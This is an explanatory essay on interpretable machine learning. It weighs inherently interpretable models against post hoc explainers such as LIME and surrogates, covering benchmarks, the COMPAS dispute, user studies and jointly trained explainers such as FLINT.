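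Real models have many adjustable numbers, so the proof replaces the intervals with balls in a space of models. If every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, then each ball of radius δ that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls that fit inside it.

Random variation in the outcomes makes a large set of about equally good models more likely. Rudin and colleagues explain that this variation makes the measured loss differ more between samples, so complex models more easily fit chance patterns in the training data. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are about equally good.

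It is usually impossible to list the whole set, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different kinds of model perform similarly when trained on the same data. Very different kinds of model do perform similarly on the FICO data.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every complex model has a simple one close to it. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the prize-winning FICO entry, suggests why this assumption was plausible for credit data. Each of the 23 features already meant something to people, so the algorithm did not have to construct better ones.

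The proof also shows only that a simple model exists, and finding it can be computationally hard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular data sets and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. For classification, no method was consistently best, and a data set's characteristics did not reliably show which one to choose.

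### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find that interpretable models predict slightly worse than black boxes, though the gap is sometimes large. Selbæk and Hammer compared models on 13 real data sets by how well they ranked positive cases above negative ones. Four black boxes averaged 0.917. An additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and sums the results, scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883.

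These figures support part of Rudin's case. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman believed in a trade-off because his simple models were too simple. A linear model has to change its estimate by the same amount for every extra year of age, whereas an additive model can let a person's estimated risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off. In Selbæk and Hammer's results, replacing straight lines with curves closes half the gap to the black boxes.

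Selbæk and Hammer nevertheless lean towards a black box with a separate explanation. They built a predictor from the output of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. This predictor scored 0.895, so the explanation carried almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model did. But by their analysis, the black boxes' remaining advantage comes from interactions between features, which explanations of this form can't convey. Someone who chose the black box for its extra accuracy would therefore get an explanation that leaves out the source of that accuracy.

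An additive model can include interactions by adding terms for pairs of features. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model on 300 tabular data sets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. The pair terms make the model harder to understand, since 20 features form 190 pairs, but the team found that a version without them performed worse.

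The team also tested the model on cases from regions of the data kept out of training. Its performance dropped less than LightGBM's, a leading black box built from many decision trees, on 18 of 22 data sets. Two data sets account for over 60% of the average advantage, so the size of that advantage is uncertain. But if the result holds up, the model could lose a little accuracy on familiar cases and gain accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

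*XNNTab* (2025) shows how much the performance lost by using an interpretable model can vary. It compares models on seven tabular data sets, scoring each from 0 to 1. On one data set, the best black box scored 0.815 and a decision tree 0.787. On another, the best black box scored 0.638, the tree 0.448 and logistic regression 0.224. The paper's own neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable, scored 0.634 on that second data set, but on a third it scored 0.878 against the best black box's 0.942.

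*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a similar pattern in 16 classification tasks from drug research, where black boxes were more accurate but the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model was limited. Premise 2 is therefore true of some tabular tasks, but it is a poor default assumption. The loss is often small enough that a team should measure it before giving up on an interpretable predictor.

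### Images and language

Rudin doesn't apply the argument to every problem. The 2025 paper distinguishes noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems where the inputs determine the answer. For example, two people with identical credit histories may behave differently, but the contents of a photograph determine whether it shows a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image and language tasks, and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

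The form of the inputs probably matters as well as the noise. Knee grading is noisy, since doctors often disagree about the grade, but its raw inputs are pixels, and a short formula over pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Someone first has to turn the pixels into meaningful measurements. When Irfan and colleagues did this, the model that used only the measurements was 12 percentage points less accurate than the one that also used learned image features, though better measurements might narrow the gap.

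Rudin's main counterexample for images is the prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. For example, it classifies a bird by how closely its head or feathers match those of a known species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. However, a person can follow only the last steps, because ordinary network layers still compute the features that determine whether two heads count as similar.

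Researchers have measured lower accuracy in language models both when they trained a model to be easy to check and when they forced most of a network's connections to zero.

### Rejecting both camps

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should look beyond both post hoc explanation and models that are interpretable by design. Its main concern is faithfulness, because a convincing but false explanation gives people unjustified confidence in a model.

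They object that interpretable design often covers only part of a network. Some language models, for example, compute "attention" weights, which determine how much each position in a text contributes to the next step. The weights are easy to read, and researchers took them to show which words mattered. But earlier layers may have mixed information from several words into each position, so a large weight on a position need not mean that the word there was important.

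Post hoc methods have a different problem. Researchers keep proposing them and then discovering that they are unreliable. For example, a popular method called probing tests whether a network's internal numbers encode something like grammar, but some studies found equally strong signs of grammar in untrained networks. Madsen and colleagues argue that without any guarantee of faithfulness, nobody would recognize a good post hoc method if one were developed.

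Madsen and colleagues also doubt that accuracy is the main reason companies use black boxes. They think companies want general-purpose models that they can use immediately, and that few have the expertise to build an interpretable one for each task. If they are right, the drawback in premise 2 comes partly from where the field has put its effort, and it could shrink if more people worked on interpretable models. But they go too far when they call basic interpretable models such as decision trees uncompetitive, since the seven-group tree for the FICO data matched a neural network.

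The paper does leave a place for the older approaches. A post hoc explanation can suggest which part of a gene to investigate, for example, because an experiment will then test the suggestion. For other uses, it describes three alternatives:

- **Training the predictor to suit an explanation method.** The predictor learns to be accurate while relying on what the explanation identifies as important. This can still involve two models, but the explainer may learn to hide the answer in its explanation.
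- **Making faithfulness easy to measure.** A natural test is to delete the words that an explanation calls important and see whether the prediction changes. Ordinary models may react simply because they have never seen text with gaps, so researchers include such text in training.
- **Having the model explain itself.** One model produces both the answer and the explanation, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that such explanations are faithful, which they attribute to training on examples from people who can't see how the model works.

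## Whether a simpler model can explain a complex one

The argument for using two models also requires that an explainer can describe a predictor accurately enough (premise 3) and that people can use the description (premise 4). Both premises are easiest to test with surrogates, because analysts fit surrogates to a finished predictor.

A *global surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the predictor over its whole range of inputs. The analyst runs the predictor on a large set of inputs and trains a small decision tree or a linear formula on the predictor's outputs instead of the true answers. The analyst then measures how often the two models agree on new inputs. If they agree often enough, people treat the surrogate as an explanation of the predictor.

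A small decision tree is unlikely to match a large network on all inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore proposed LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It uses a *local surrogate*, a simpler model that only has to match the predictor on inputs similar to the one being explained.

### How LIME works

LIME needs nothing from the predictor except its outputs, so it works with any kind of model. To explain why a predictor put a message in a certain category, an analyst would:

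1. Divide the message into parts that people recognise, in this case words. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, removing a random selection of the parts from each. In a photograph, grey replaces a removed patch.
3. Run the predictor on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
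5. Fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, using only a few of the parts. The coefficients of those parts are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation for an input x is the formula g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the predictor, z is an altered copy, and z′ marks each part of the original as present (1) or absent (0) in that copy. L is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the predictor's outputs and the formula's. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original x grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks.

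Ω penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any formula with more than K parts, so in practice it limits the formula's length. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a fitting method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients.

The choice of σ can change the explanation greatly. Suppose a spam filter outputs 0.9 for any message that contains "prize" or "winner" and 0.1 for any other message, and an analyst wants to know why it gave 0.9 to a message containing both. Removing these words in every combination gives four versions of the message, including the original. The analyst uses each version once, takes the number of removed words as the distance, and fits a formula with a constant term. With σ = 1, each word gets a coefficient of 0.05, which suggests that neither matters much. With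 σ = 2, each gets 0.29. Neither formula can express the filter's rule, which is that either word is enough for a score of 0.9.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear formula may fit badly if the predictor is far from linear even around a single input, and they suggested reporting how well it fits. They also pointed out that the choice of parts can rule out the true explanation. For example, if a predictor labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of patches will reveal that. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that choosing the copies at random also introduces uncertainty into LIME's explanations.

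LIME's explanations can still describe a predictor accurately. In one test, the team trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME identified more than 90% of those words. This is direct evidence of faithfulness, but only for models simple enough to understand without LIME.

The team also tried LIME on a less transparent model, which sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. Training it without many of these words lowered its accuracy on the held-out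 messages to 88.6% but raised it on the websites to 69.0%, so the explanation had identified a real flaw that didn't show up in held-out accuracy.

### What average fidelity hides

Analysts usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the predictor on every case in nine tenths of the data and on half the cases in the remaining tenth. Its fidelity is

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

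A simpler model can agree with a complex one in 95% of cases overall but in only 50% of cases within a particular tenth of the data. For a yes-or-no decision, 50% agreement is no better than tossing a coin, so the simpler model's explanations are worthless for anyone whose case falls in that tenth, despite its 95% rating.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that surrogates tend to be less accurate near the predictor's decision boundary, where a small change in the input would change the output. People whose cases fall near that boundary may well be the ones who most want an explanation. For example, a loan applicant who narrowly misses the threshold has more reason to ask why than one who was never close.

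Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. If a predictor flags 5% of transactions as fraud, a surrogate that never flags anything has 95% fidelity but explains none of the flags.

Fidelity can also fall when the mix of cases changes. If the difficult cases in the first example grow from a tenth of the total to four tenths, fidelity drops to 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%, although neither model has changed. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proves more generally that if a simplified model is systematically wrong in some region, a shift of the data towards that region will expose the error. The proof compares the simplified model with the true pattern in the data rather than with a predictor, but the arithmetic is the same. The harm is proportional to the size of the shift.

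Analysts can address much of this problem by reporting fidelity separately for different kinds of cases, especially those near the threshold. But no breakdown of fidelity can show whether the surrogate reaches the complex model's answers for the same reasons.

### The rationalisation objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a simpler model used to explain a complex one must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the complex model perfectly, people wouldn't need the complex model. If the simpler model is wrong in a tenth of cases, Rudin says, people can't trust its explanations, and therefore can't trust the complex model either.

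This argument is strongest against global surrogates. LIME's formula is for one loan applicant, so its errors on other applicants may not matter. A user can also check whether the surrogate and the predictor give the same output in the case at hand, and ignore the explanation if they don't.

Rudin's more serious complaint is that a surrogate with high fidelity can still be unfaithful, explaining a decision with a plausible reason that the predictor did not use. Psychologists call this rationalisation when people do it to explain their own decisions, and critics have applied the word to surrogates.

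Even a correct explanation can leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two almost identical heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps may correctly show which part of the image the network uses, but they don't explain how the network uses it.

### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts across the United States use its scores in decisions about bail and parole. The developer keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can study only the scores.

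Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. In their model, which included race, Black defendants got higher scores than others with the same age, sex and criminal history. The journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, objected that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The company's documentation also described the formula as linear in age. They checked this by looking at the lowest score at each age. Defendants with these scores mostly had no criminal history, so age should account for nearly all the differences between their scores. If the documentation were right, the lowest scores would fall along a straight line. Instead, the score dropped by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 until 50, and 0.021 after that.

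An invented example shows how a mistake about age can produce a false finding about race. Suppose that a predictor uses only age. Its score is 8 at age 20 and halves every 20 years, so it is 4 at age 40 and 2 at age 60. In the available data, everyone in group A is 20 or 60, and everyone in group B is 40. An analyst who assumes that age has a linear effect will get this surrogate:

score = 10 − 0.15 × age + 1 (for members of group A only)

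The surrogate reproduces every score in the data, so its fidelity is 100%. But the predictor ignores group membership, and the surrogate adds the extra point only because a straight line can't follow the curve. A 40-year-old member of group A would reveal the mistake, since the surrogate gives 5 and the predictor gives 4. Real groups overlap much more than these, but the same error can arise when groups differ in age.

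When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the curved age effect, they found that the rest of the COMPAS score did not necessarily depend on race. This is weaker than a finding that COMPAS ignores race. Their reconstruction is also a simplified model, because they had no data on the 22 questions about work, education and drug use, and had to assume that the score is a sum of separate parts. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the result without the company's formula. So two simplified models of COMPAS supported different conclusions about race, and outsiders could not settle the question.

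Rudin proposes replacing COMPAS with the list of three rules, which is about as accurate. The list uses age and the number of past crimes, and anyone can read it to confirm that it doesn't use race. But reading the rules doesn't show whether they are fair. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

For surrogates in general, Rudin suggests the term "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations". Many surrogates describe trends in a predictor's outputs, so the new term would be less misleading.

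### More recent objections

Afroogh and colleagues argue that explaining a predictor, M₁, with a second model, M₂, is self-defeating. If M₂ is complete and faithful, then M₁ is no longer a mystery and M₂ is unnecessary. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, people need a third model to explain how M₂ relates to M₁. That model will either make the others unnecessary or require a fourth, and so on.

The argument works only if an explanation must be complete to be useful. Someone can find where M₂ goes wrong by running both models on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, without a third model. And if a complete M₂ made the predictor understandable, it would have succeeded.

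A related objection in the same paper is more convincing. Faithful accounts of a large network tend to be too complicated for most people, and the simpler ones they can follow tend to leave out or distort what the network does. This difficulty is real but a matter of degree, and some purposes need much less detail than others. Afroogh and colleagues accept that these methods help developers find faults in their models. They want everyone else to rely on experts who test and certify what a system does, much as doctors relied on paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works.

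Swamy, Frej and Käser raise the practical objections in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (2023; published in a journal in 2025). They say that people who use a model's predictions to make decisions need explanations that arrive within seconds, reflect what the model did, suggest an action, make sense to non-specialists and stay consistent across similar cases. They argue that post hoc methods often fail on all five. For example, Ribeiro's team needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, although faster computers have presumably reduced this.

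Their strongest evidence comes from comparisons of more than 50 explanation methods, which found that different methods systematically disagree about the same prediction. Experts choosing between explanations mostly preferred the ones that matched what they already believed, so expert approval is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Two methods may disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that both are wrong. But a user who sees only one explanation won't know that another method would have given a different one. Swamy and colleagues would rather build networks that choose a few groups of features for each case and compute the answer from those alone. People would then know for certain which features the network used, though not necessarily how it combined them.

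### Fleisher's reply

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates against the charge of rationalisation. He accepts that they compute something different from the predictor and match its outputs imperfectly. But he argues that they can still give people real understanding, because scientists routinely learn from models with the same two faults.

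One of his examples is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, where R is a constant. The law treats gas molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. Real molecules do attract each other, and a more complicated equation that allows for this is accurate over a wider range of conditions. But a student who learns the simple law still learns something about how gases behave.

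Fleisher's other example uses a less realistic model. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that finds no food may get regurgitated blood from another bat. Biologists use a repeated game, in which players who return favours do better in the long run, to explain how this habit could have evolved. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. This assumption is false, but it removes the effects of chance and makes the benefit of returning favours easier to see.

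Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods like these *idealisations*. Fleisher explains how they can help by relying on an account in which people understand why something happened if they grasp an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in what happens when someone intervenes. If changing only X changes Y in a range of circumstances, X is a cause of Y. An explanation can get one such pattern right while misrepresenting many others.

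He then argues that LIME misrepresents predictors in the same helpful ways. Its formula is simple enough to follow. It sets most coefficients to zero to show which features make no important difference, just as the gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules. It also focuses on small changes to the input, as the bat model focuses on favours. Learning that a slightly higher income would have been enough is more useful to a rejected loan applicant than a description of every calculation in the network.

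Fleisher concludes only that nothing in principle prevents a surrogate from providing understanding. He thinks each surrogate still needs evidence in its favour, as scientific models do, because a badly wrong model can also be simple. He concedes that explanation methods often disagree with each other, that some are easy to manipulate, and that successful uses may currently be rare.

### Which simplifications are harmless

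Fleisher's reply rebuts the claim that any difference between a surrogate and the predictor invalidates the surrogate's explanation. It does not show how people can recognise a harmful difference, and COMPAS is a good case for testing this.

ProPublica's model had all the properties that Fleisher finds in LIME. It was simple, it left out most of the 137 questionnaire answers behind the COMPAS score, and it focused on the pattern the journalists cared about. If Rudin and colleagues are right, it was also wrong about that pattern, so these properties aren't enough to tell a useful idealisation from a misleading one.

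Whether a simpler model is good enough depends on the question being asked. Fitting a straight line for age does no harm if the question is whether older defendants usually get lower scores, but it can ruin an answer about race, because the race term may absorb the error. Physicists, by contrast, know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, because they can measure real gases.

Fleisher's definition of a causal pattern suggests the right test. An analyst can change only the defendant's race in the input and run the predictor again. In the invented example, the score would stay the same, which would show that the surrogate is wrong to add a point for group A. Nobody outside the company that makes COMPAS could run this test on it. Even with access, an analyst would detect only the direct use of race, because other questionnaire answers could act as proxies for it.

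LIME runs tests of this kind automatically, so the COMPAS dispute is stronger evidence against models fitted to recorded scores than against LIME. But LIME's altered copies have the same weakness that Madsen and colleagues saw in deletion tests. A predictor's output may change because the text has gaps rather than because particular words are missing.

Some explanations also have to meet a higher standard. Fleisher holds that people who are refused a loan, a job or their freedom are owed the real reason. If a bank tells an applicant that their income was too low, low income must actually have driven the decision. An approximate explanation could meet this standard only if it identifies the right cause, though it may get the size of the effect slightly wrong.

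Premise 3 can therefore be true of a surrogate, but it has to be established for each predictor and question, and a high fidelity score isn't enough.

### Whether people make better decisions with explanations

Premise 4 can fail even when premise 3 holds. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, describes a dilemma in which explanations either reflect the model but are unusable, or are ones people find helpful but have little to do with the model.

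Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested premise 4 and avoided doubts about faithfulness by showing people the predictor itself, a linear model of New York apartment prices. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people recruited online estimated prices with or without the model's help. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. All four groups with a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed between them.

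For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model clearly guessed its predictions best. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of participants who used an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

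The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overestimated the price of an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. More surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

A second experiment with 750 people and typical American prices gave nearly the same results. The later experiments suggest that the problem was too much information. When 1,000 new participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants got a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the coefficients almost disappeared, so a better display may solve this problem. The participants were also not property experts,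 who might have noticed three bathrooms and one bedroom on their own.

More recent studies mostly test explanations in words or highlighted text, and find that people follow the AI more but are not much better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overruled went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. If both estimates are right, explanations would raise accuracy by about 3.3 percentage points with an AI that is right 80% of the time:

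0.8 × 4.7 − 0.2 × 2.3 ≈ 3.3

That gain is useful, but it would come from people trusting an accurate AI more, so a less accurate AI would produce a smaller gain. According to the paper, we should not conclude that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on the AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions, and fewer of the people who read them outperformed the AI. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the paper found that explanations based on features or rules often helped no more than the AI's prediction alone.

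Experts don't necessarily do better. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who received AI advice with explanations. Among dermatologists, explained advice was no better than plain advice. Combining independent judgements from people and the AI, instead of showing people the advice, raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. This approach beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

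Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which explanations did not help clinicians notice that an AI was biased. The 457 clinicians were diagnosing acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used the biased AI with explanations. That drop includes the effect of the biased predictions themselves, so it doesn't show that the explanations reduced accuracy.

When explanations do help, the reason may be unrelated to faithfulness. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive texts. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Researchers who compared LIME only with no explanation would attribute this effect to LIME.

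The results are more encouraging when people use explanations to judge a predictor as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway.

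The same team asked people without training in machine learning to improve the classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host". Participants read LIME's explanations and marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, the classifier was much more accurate on the religion websites. Each series of three rounds took about 11 minutes.

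These tasks are easier partly because a person can see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf without knowing whether any particular prediction is right, and because the same bad reason appears in many predictions. Someone deciding a single case has to work out whether this prediction is wrong, and the features behind it may look sensible whether it is right or wrong. Premise 4 therefore has better support when developers and auditors are looking for flaws in a predictor than when a doctor or judge is deciding whether to accept one of its predictions.

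## Training a predictor and its explainer together

LIME and other surrogates explain a predictor that is already finished. If the explanation fits badly, the analyst can try a different explainer, but the predictor stays the same. Joint training removes this restriction. The predictor f and the explainer g remain distinct, and people still use f's output as the answer, but the training program adjusts both models to minimise a single total:

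L_pred(f) + L_int(f, g)

L_pred is the ordinary loss, which falls as f's answers get closer to the labels. L_int measures how badly g explains f, for example by how far apart their outputs are. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) calls the problem of minimizing both losses together "supervised learning with interpretation". Training can lower L_int by improving g, as in post hoc explanation, or by making f easier to explain, which risks making f less accurate.

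The designers also decide what the two models share, which affects how much g can reveal about f:

- *Outputs.* If g learns only from f's outputs, it can describe how f behaves, but nothing ties it to f's internal computation.
- *Labels.* If g also learns from the correct answers, the two models may agree just because both are right.
- *Gradients.* If the gradient of L_int reaches f's weights, training changes f to suit g. This can make g's description more accurate without making it a description of f's internal steps.
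- *Layers.* If g reads f's hidden layers, it starts from features that f really computed, but it may use them differently.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) combine these in *A Joint Learning Framework for Bridging Defect Prediction and Interpretation*. They predict which pieces of software contain bugs and use a type of decision tree as g. Their total loss includes a separate label loss for g, so some of g's agreement with f may have nothing to do with how f works. They partly address this with another term that compares the two models' internal features.

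### Predictors that suit simple local explanations

The least intrusive kind of joint training shares only outputs and gradients. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling*, describe it as a cooperative game between a predictor and a set of simple explainers. Around each training input xᵢ they define a neighbourhood of similar inputs, and fit a simple model gᵢ to f's outputs there. In the basic version, the total to minimise is

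Σᵢ [ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · (average of d(f(x), gᵢ(x)) over the neighbourhood of xᵢ) ]

where yᵢ is the correct answer, d measures disagreement and λ sets how much disagreement counts. As in LIME, each simple model only has to match f locally.

For example, suppose that three inputs with labels 1, 2 and 6 form one neighbourhood, and the explainer must give the same number for all three. With squared errors and λ = 1, a predictor f that can give any output will output 2, 2.5 and 4.5, each halfway between the label and the mean of 3. Its average squared disagreement with the explainer falls from 4.67 to 1.17, but it no longer matches the labels.

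Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off on vibration readings from machine bearings. The predictor was a neural network that forecast the next 20 readings from the previous 80, and the explainers were linear formulas.

| Weight on agreement (λ) | Prediction error (×100) | Disagreement with the local formulas (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.14 | 4.20 |
| 0.1 | 8.06 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 8.31 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 9.28 | 1.13 |
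| Linear model used as the predictor | 9.83 | 0 |

A small penalty made the forecasts slightly more accurate, presumably because it discouraged the network from fitting noise, but it hardly reduced the disagreement. The largest penalty removed most of the disagreement, but also about two thirds of the network's advantage over the linear model.

A later version of the method had better results on molecules. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, predicted 12 kinds of toxicity and used small decision trees as explainers. Joint training raised the predictor's ranking score from 0.815 to 0.826. A similar score for how well the trees reproduced the predictor's ranking of the test molecules rose from 0.922 to 0.967. Agreement within neighbourhoods, where the explanations apply, improved less, from 0.735 to 0.759. The team also tried a strict limit on disagreement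 in every neighbourhood instead of an average penalty. This raised local agreement only to 0.764 and lowered the predictor's score to 0.744.

The neighbourhoods also have to be large enough for the penalty to have an effect. A linear formula with d coefficients can usually fit d points exactly, whatever f does, so it needs neighbourhoods of at least d + 1 points. A decision tree of depth k can have 2ᵏ leaves, so it needs at least 2ᵏ + 1 points. About 40% of the molecules had neighbourhoods of two or fewer points, so the penalty probably had little effect on them.

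*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) adapts the idea to tabular data. At each step, the method samples points around a training input, fits a linear formula to f's outputs at those points and adds the formula's error to the loss. It uses this formula only during training. Afterwards, LIME or a similar method explains the finished predictor.

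On the regression data sets, the fidelity and stability of explanations generated after training improved by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%. The predictors were more accurate on three of these data sets and about as accurate on the rest. The explanations also tended to be simpler. For one entry in a housing data set, LIME gave non-zero weights to all 11 features with the ordinary model, but to only 7 with the new one. Participants in a user study had to use explanations to change a model's prediction, and they found this easier with the new model.

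A closer local fit improves fidelity but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor trained this way is not necessarily interpretable itself, and claim only that it approximately follows the simple behaviour.

### FLINT

Parekh and colleagues tied the explainer more closely to the predictor by letting it read the predictor's hidden layers. In their system, FLINT, the predictor is an ordinary image classifier. A small network, Ψ, takes the numbers from one or two of its later hidden layers and turns them into a short list of *attributes*, between 24 and 36 in the main experiments. Each attribute is zero or positive. A linear classifier then computes the explainer's answer:

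g(x) = softmax(Wᵀ Φ(x)), with Φ(x) = Ψ(f's chosen hidden layers for x)

Φ(x) is the list of attributes, W contains a weight for each attribute and class, and softmax turns the class totals into probabilities. Nobody decides in advance what the attributes will represent. One turned out to respond to wheels and another to long sleeves.

The interpretation loss has three weighted parts:

L_int = β·L_of + γ·L_if + δ·L_cd

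The *output fidelity* term L_of is the cross-entropy between the answers of g and f, so minimizing it brings their answers closer together. The *input reconstruction* term L_if is the squared error of a decoder, another network that reconstructs the image from the attributes alone. Minimizing this error favors attributes that carry information about what is in the image. When the team left this term out, the explanations were still short, but most attributes no longer corresponded to a consistent visual pattern.

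The last term, L_cd, encourages *conciseness*, meaning that few attributes are active for any one image, and *diversity*, meaning that different images use different attributes. Both rely on entropy:

E(v) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Entropy is low when one attribute dominates the list v and high when all are equally active. FLINT minimises the entropy of each image's attributes and maximises the entropy of the attributes averaged over a batch of images.

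For example, suppose one image has the activations (5, 0, 0) and another has (0, 5, 0). Each list has an entropy of about 0.08, so both are concise. Their average, (2.5, 2.5, 0), has an entropy of 0.83, so the two together are diverse. If both images had the activations (5, 0, 0), the entropy of the average would be only 0.08. FLINT also penalises the total size of the activations, since entropy alone doesn't keep them from growing.

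Using all these terms from the start often made training fail. Parekh and colleagues therefore used only the prediction loss and input reconstruction for the first two rounds through the training data. They added output fidelity in the third round, and conciseness and diversity in the fourth. The timing mattered little as long as enough rounds remained. In a 25-round run on small photographs, fidelity was 93.5% with this schedule and 93.9% when the output fidelity term was added in round 10, but only 86.3% when it was added in round 24.

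### Reading a FLINT explanation

To explain a particular answer, FLINT multiplies each attribute's activation by its weight for the predicted class. It then divides these contributions by the largest one, ignoring signs, to get the *relevance* of each attribute:

rⱼ = φⱼ(x)·wⱼ / maxᵢ |φᵢ(x)·wᵢ|

Suppose three attributes have activations (2, 0.5, 0) and weights (1.5, −1, 3). Their contributions are (3, −0.5, 0), and dividing by the largest contribution, 3, gives relevances of (1, −0.17, 0). The third attribute has the largest weight, but it isn't active in this image, so it doesn't contribute to the explanation. Averaging the relevances over all the training images that the model assigns to the same class shows which attributes matter for that class in general.

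The relevance score can be misleading because it uses only the weights for the predicted class. If an attribute adds 3 to the totals for both "cat" and "dog", it can have a relevance of 1 for "cat" without helping g distinguish between them.

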